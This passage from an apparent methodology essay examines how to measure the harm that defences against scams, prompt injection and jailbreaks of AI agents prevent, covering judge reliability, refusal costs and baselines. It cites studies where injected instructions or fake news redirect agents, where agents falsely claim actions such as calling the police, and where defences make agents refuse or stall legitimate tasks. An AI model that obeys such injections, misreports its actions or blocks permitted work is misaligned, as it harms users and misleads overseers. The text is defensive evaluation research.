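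| Defence | Scam: fall in success | Scam: DPR by money | Scam with injection: fall in success | Scam with injection: DPR by money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPRO | 12% | 30% | 7% | −19% |
| SRFT | 33% | 57% | 24% | −10% |
| META-SEA | 54% | 84% | 40% | 17% |

With injection, OPRO and SRFT reduced the number of successful attacks but increased the money lost. I wouldn't put much weight on the increases. The largest loss in a single conversation anywhere in the study was over ¥40,000, and one loss of that size adds ¥250 to an average over 160 tasks, which is more than OPRO's whole increase of ¥166.

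The difference between the two attacks is much larger. Adding injection raised the success rate against the undefended model from 84.3% to 86.2% but cut its average loss to ¥891. He and colleagues suggest that blunt commands interrupt the gradual move from small requests to large ones. A scammer who wants money would leave the injection out, except against a model with META-SEA, which lost ¥741 with injection and ¥562 without. If each system faces the attack that costs it more, the DPR is 79% for META-SEA, 57% for SRFT and 30% for OPRO.

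Financial loss is also an incomplete measure of harm. Stealing a password counts as a successful attack in this study but adds nothing to the financial loss. The averages also cover only the user's money. Some tasks give the agent its own allowance, which accounted for 69.4% of the losses in those tasks.

Some studies report how much an attack costs the attacker, which is useful but doesn't measure harm. In *SecPO* (2026), automated attacks on an undefended model succeeded 81.3% of the time and cost an average of $0.88 per success. An existing defence, Meta-SecAlign, barely changed the success rate (78.8%) but raised the cost to $5.92. The paper's own defence cut the rate to 8.8% and raised the cost to $34.90. Meta-SecAlign might therefore deter an attacker with little to gain, but would hardly deter one who expects to steal thousands of dollars.

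### A harm score with no baseline

*DREAM*, the test of AI agents mentioned earlier, has a score called "damage mitigation", which sounds like a DPR. An automated attacker links small steps into chains that cross several simulated systems. For each chain, the evaluator averages the impact of the steps that succeeded, on a scale from 0 to 100. Damage mitigation is 100 minus the mean of these averages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 76.80 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 60.27.

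The score measures the level of harm, not the share prevented, because its formula has no undefended baseline. Gemini's score of 60.27 means that the mean impact was 39.73. The safeguards prevented about half of the damage if the same agent without them would have had a mean impact of 80, but none if it would have been 39.73 anyway.

Averaging over successful steps can also lower the score when a defence reduces the total impact. Suppose three steps succeed with impacts of 10, 10 and 70, which average 30 and give a score of 70. If a defence then blocks the two minor steps, the total impact falls from 90 to 70, but the average rises to 70 and the score drops to 30.

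*DREAM* includes one comparison with and without a defence. Adding strict safety instructions to Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the attack success rate from 76% to 83% and lowered the overall defence score, which reflects the severity of whole chains, from 40.89 to 36.62. Three ordinary runs of the same model scored between 40.00 and 42.29, so the drop is probably more than noise. Damage mitigation fell too, so a DPR calculated from mean impact would be negative.

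The models also ranked differently on success rate and severity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate of the 12 agents, at 24%, but the five-step attacks that succeeded against it were the most severe.

### How well model judges agree with people

A program can read a payment from a log, but deciding whether an answer is harmful requires judgement. Evaluators usually give another language model the request, the answer and a rubric, and ask it for a score.

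*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses a typical five-point rubric, from outright refusal (1) through partial compliance (3) to full compliance (5). People labelled 6,642 answers with it. They rated whether the model was trying to comply, not whether its instructions would work, so a useless answer can still score 5. A DPR based on these scores measures how much compliance a defence prevents, which may differ from the harm it prevents.

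Several studies found close agreement between judges and people. In *RedDarwin* (2026), two people reviewed 100 answers and agreed with the judge on whether the attack had succeeded in 95% and 96% of them. *PAST2HARM* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.87 between a judge's severity scores and human ratings. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), which covers Indian languages, used Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.81 to 0.84 for safe-or-unsafe verdicts and lower for graded scores.

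Other studies found much less agreement. In *MultiBreak* (2026), kappa for a single judge ranged from 0.12 to 0.83 depending on which model had written the answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges were on average only slightly better than chance. Its test was hard because another judge had already marked every answer as harmful, which removed the obvious refusals. But answers marked as harmful are the ones counted in an attacker's success rate.

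The choice of judge can greatly change the measured harm. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human verdicts on 596 answers. For every 100 answers that people considered harmful, a classifier trained for this task flagged about 117, including false alarms. Three small general-purpose models flagged about 80, 19 and 7. The wording of the judge's task also affects its verdicts. *SoK* (2025), a survey, found that one judge's verdicts on the same answers shifted by 71 to 87 percentage points depending on whether the judge was given the original harmful request or the attacker's disguised version.

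A DPR can survive a bad judge if the judge is equally bad in every condition. Let h be the true share of harmful answers, r the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and f the share of harmless ones it flags by mistake. The measured share is

rh + f(1 − h) = f + (r − f)h

If r is above f and both stay the same across all three conditions, they cancel out of the DPR, as a change of units does. Suppose the true shares are 0% with no attack, 80% under attack and 40% with a defence, for a DPR of 50%. A judge with r = 0.9 and f = 0.1 measures 10%, 74% and 42%, and the DPR is still 32/64 = 50%. Assuming that L_0 is zero, instead of measuring it with the same judge, would give 32/74, or 43%.

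The cancellation fails if the defence changes how answers look. Suppose the defended model puts a polite warning before its harmful answers, and the judge now detects only half of them. The judge then measures 26% instead of 42%, and the DPR rises to 75% although the defence prevents no more harm. The *MultiBreak* results suggest this could happen with any defence that retrains a model. An evaluator should therefore have people check a separate sample of answers from each condition.

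Another weakness of graded scores is that the DPR depends on the gaps between them, while a rank correlation shows only that a judge puts answers in roughly the right order. Owiredu-Ashley's three model judges gave the same level as the rule-based program in 86% to 97% of runs, but they all scored the L6 chains as L4. With the steepest weights above, that mistake alone would change the DPR of spotlighting from −80% to −16%.

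Grading the harm of each attack sometimes adds little to the success rate. In *Overlooked Safety Vulnerability in LLMs* (2026), success rates and average harm scores correlated at 0.974. Part of that correlation comes from the study's method, because the same model judged both and the harm score was taken from a successful answer whenever there was one. But if successful attacks all do similar harm, measuring the success rate is enough.

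### Refused requests and unfinished tasks

A model that refuses everything can't be jailbroken, so refusals of harmless requests have to count as clean cost. He et al. also gave each agent 40 legitimate requests in Chinese from the user's real contacts. Undefended Qwen3-8B completed all of them, and the META-SEA version completed 87.5%. If an unfinished request costs the user ¥100, then by the earlier break-even formula META-SEA is worthwhile when more than about one conversation in 240 is a scam. On the English requests, the META-SEA version completed 90% and the undefended model completed 70%.

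A defence's measured loss on clean requests can depend on whether we count unfinished tasks or explicit refusals. GPT-5.4 completed only 27.5% of the Chinese requests, with or without an added safety prompt, but its explicit refusals rose from 45% to 55% with the prompt. The loss from the prompt is therefore zero if we count unfinished tasks, and 10 percentage points if we count refusals. Unfinished tasks are the better measure for most users, because they gain nothing from an agent that stalls without refusing.

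Agents can also claim to have done things they haven't, such as calling the police. With OPRO, such false claims in the ordinary scam tests rose from 120 to 238, while META-SEA cut them to 37. Neither the success rate nor the money lost includes these claims.

A similar problem arises when AI agents repair software. In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents fix ten security holes in a pharmacy's management program, and counted a fix only if the program still worked afterwards. A standard team of cooperating agents closed up to 60% of the holes with patches that broke the service. An evaluator who only repeated the attack would have counted those patches as successes.

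Attacks can also stop an agent from finishing its user's tasks. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) follows AgentDojo in measuring "utility", the share of user tasks completed, with and without an attack. The recovery formula can use these figures directly. Suppose an agent completes 80% of tasks normally and 50% under attack. Suppose also that a defence makes it abandon any task that involves suspicious text, so the attacker never succeeds but the agent completes only 20% of tasks. The recovery is then (20 − 50) / (80 − 50), or −100%.

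Reporting only utility would be just as misleading. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) compares two defences on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. Both had a utility of 57.5%, down from 65.5% with no defence, but a series of increasingly strong attacks succeeded 75.5% of the time against one and 30.0% against the other. The paper also criticises InjecAgent, an older benchmark, for not measuring utility. *LivePI* (2026) more carefully tests its defence on 123 ordinary tasks as well as on attacks, and reports that the defence interfered very little with the ordinary tasks.

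### What would have happened without the attack

An agent's clean loss L_0 depends on what it would have done without the attack, and a different outcome isn't necessarily worse. The judge in *On Task, Off Track* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injections close to the user's real task, compares the attacker's goal with the normal result and counts harm only if there is a concrete bad consequence. If an injected instruction makes an agent book a different but equally good hotel, the attack has succeeded but caused no harm.

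Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, use the opposite rule. They planted false headlines in the news read by share-trading agents and counted an attack as successful if the agent's decision changed. Fabricated news succeeded 62% of the time. Each injection led the agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000, which is the amount at risk. The amount lost is the difference between what the portfolio is later worth and what it would have been worth without the headline. If the agent sells because of a fake story and the price then falls, the portfolio ends up worth more than it would have been without the attack.

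The baseline for changed decisions may not be zero either. Wang and Saxena made the model's answers slightly random in the attacked runs but not in the unattacked run they compared them with, so some decisions might have changed even without the attack. Repeating the unattacked run with the same randomness would show how many.

Prevented harm is harder to measure for jailbreaks, because the attacker may be able to get the same information elsewhere. Suppose the loss is how far somebody gets with a dangerous project, from 0 to 100. A web search gets them to 50 and a jailbroken model gets them to 60. A defended model gives vague answers that would get them only to 20, so they use the web search instead and reach 50.

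| What the evaluator measures | L_0 | L_A | L_D | Damage | DPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answers alone | 0 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 67% |
| How far the person gets | 50 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 100% |

The top row shows how well the model sticks to its rules, and the bottom row shows how much safer the defence makes the world. The DPR is higher in the bottom row, but the defence prevents only 10 points of damage there, compared with 40 in the top row. If a web search also got the person to 60, the attack would do no damage and the ratio would be undefined.

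Evaluators can easily overstate what is available elsewhere. Even if every fact is online, a beginner may be unable to collect the facts, put them in order and notice mistakes, and a model might help with that. A fair baseline needs people to attempt the task, or a safe substitute, without the model. The baseline will also differ between people, since an expert may gain nothing from a model that helps a beginner a great deal.

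Including other companies' models in the baseline can hide harm that developers could prevent together. Suppose two models can each get the person to 60 when jailbroken. Either developer can truthfully say that jailbreaking its model does no damage, because the person could use the other one. But if both developers defended their models, the person would get only to 50. An evaluator interested in the combined effect should therefore measure L_A with both models undefended and L_D with both defended.
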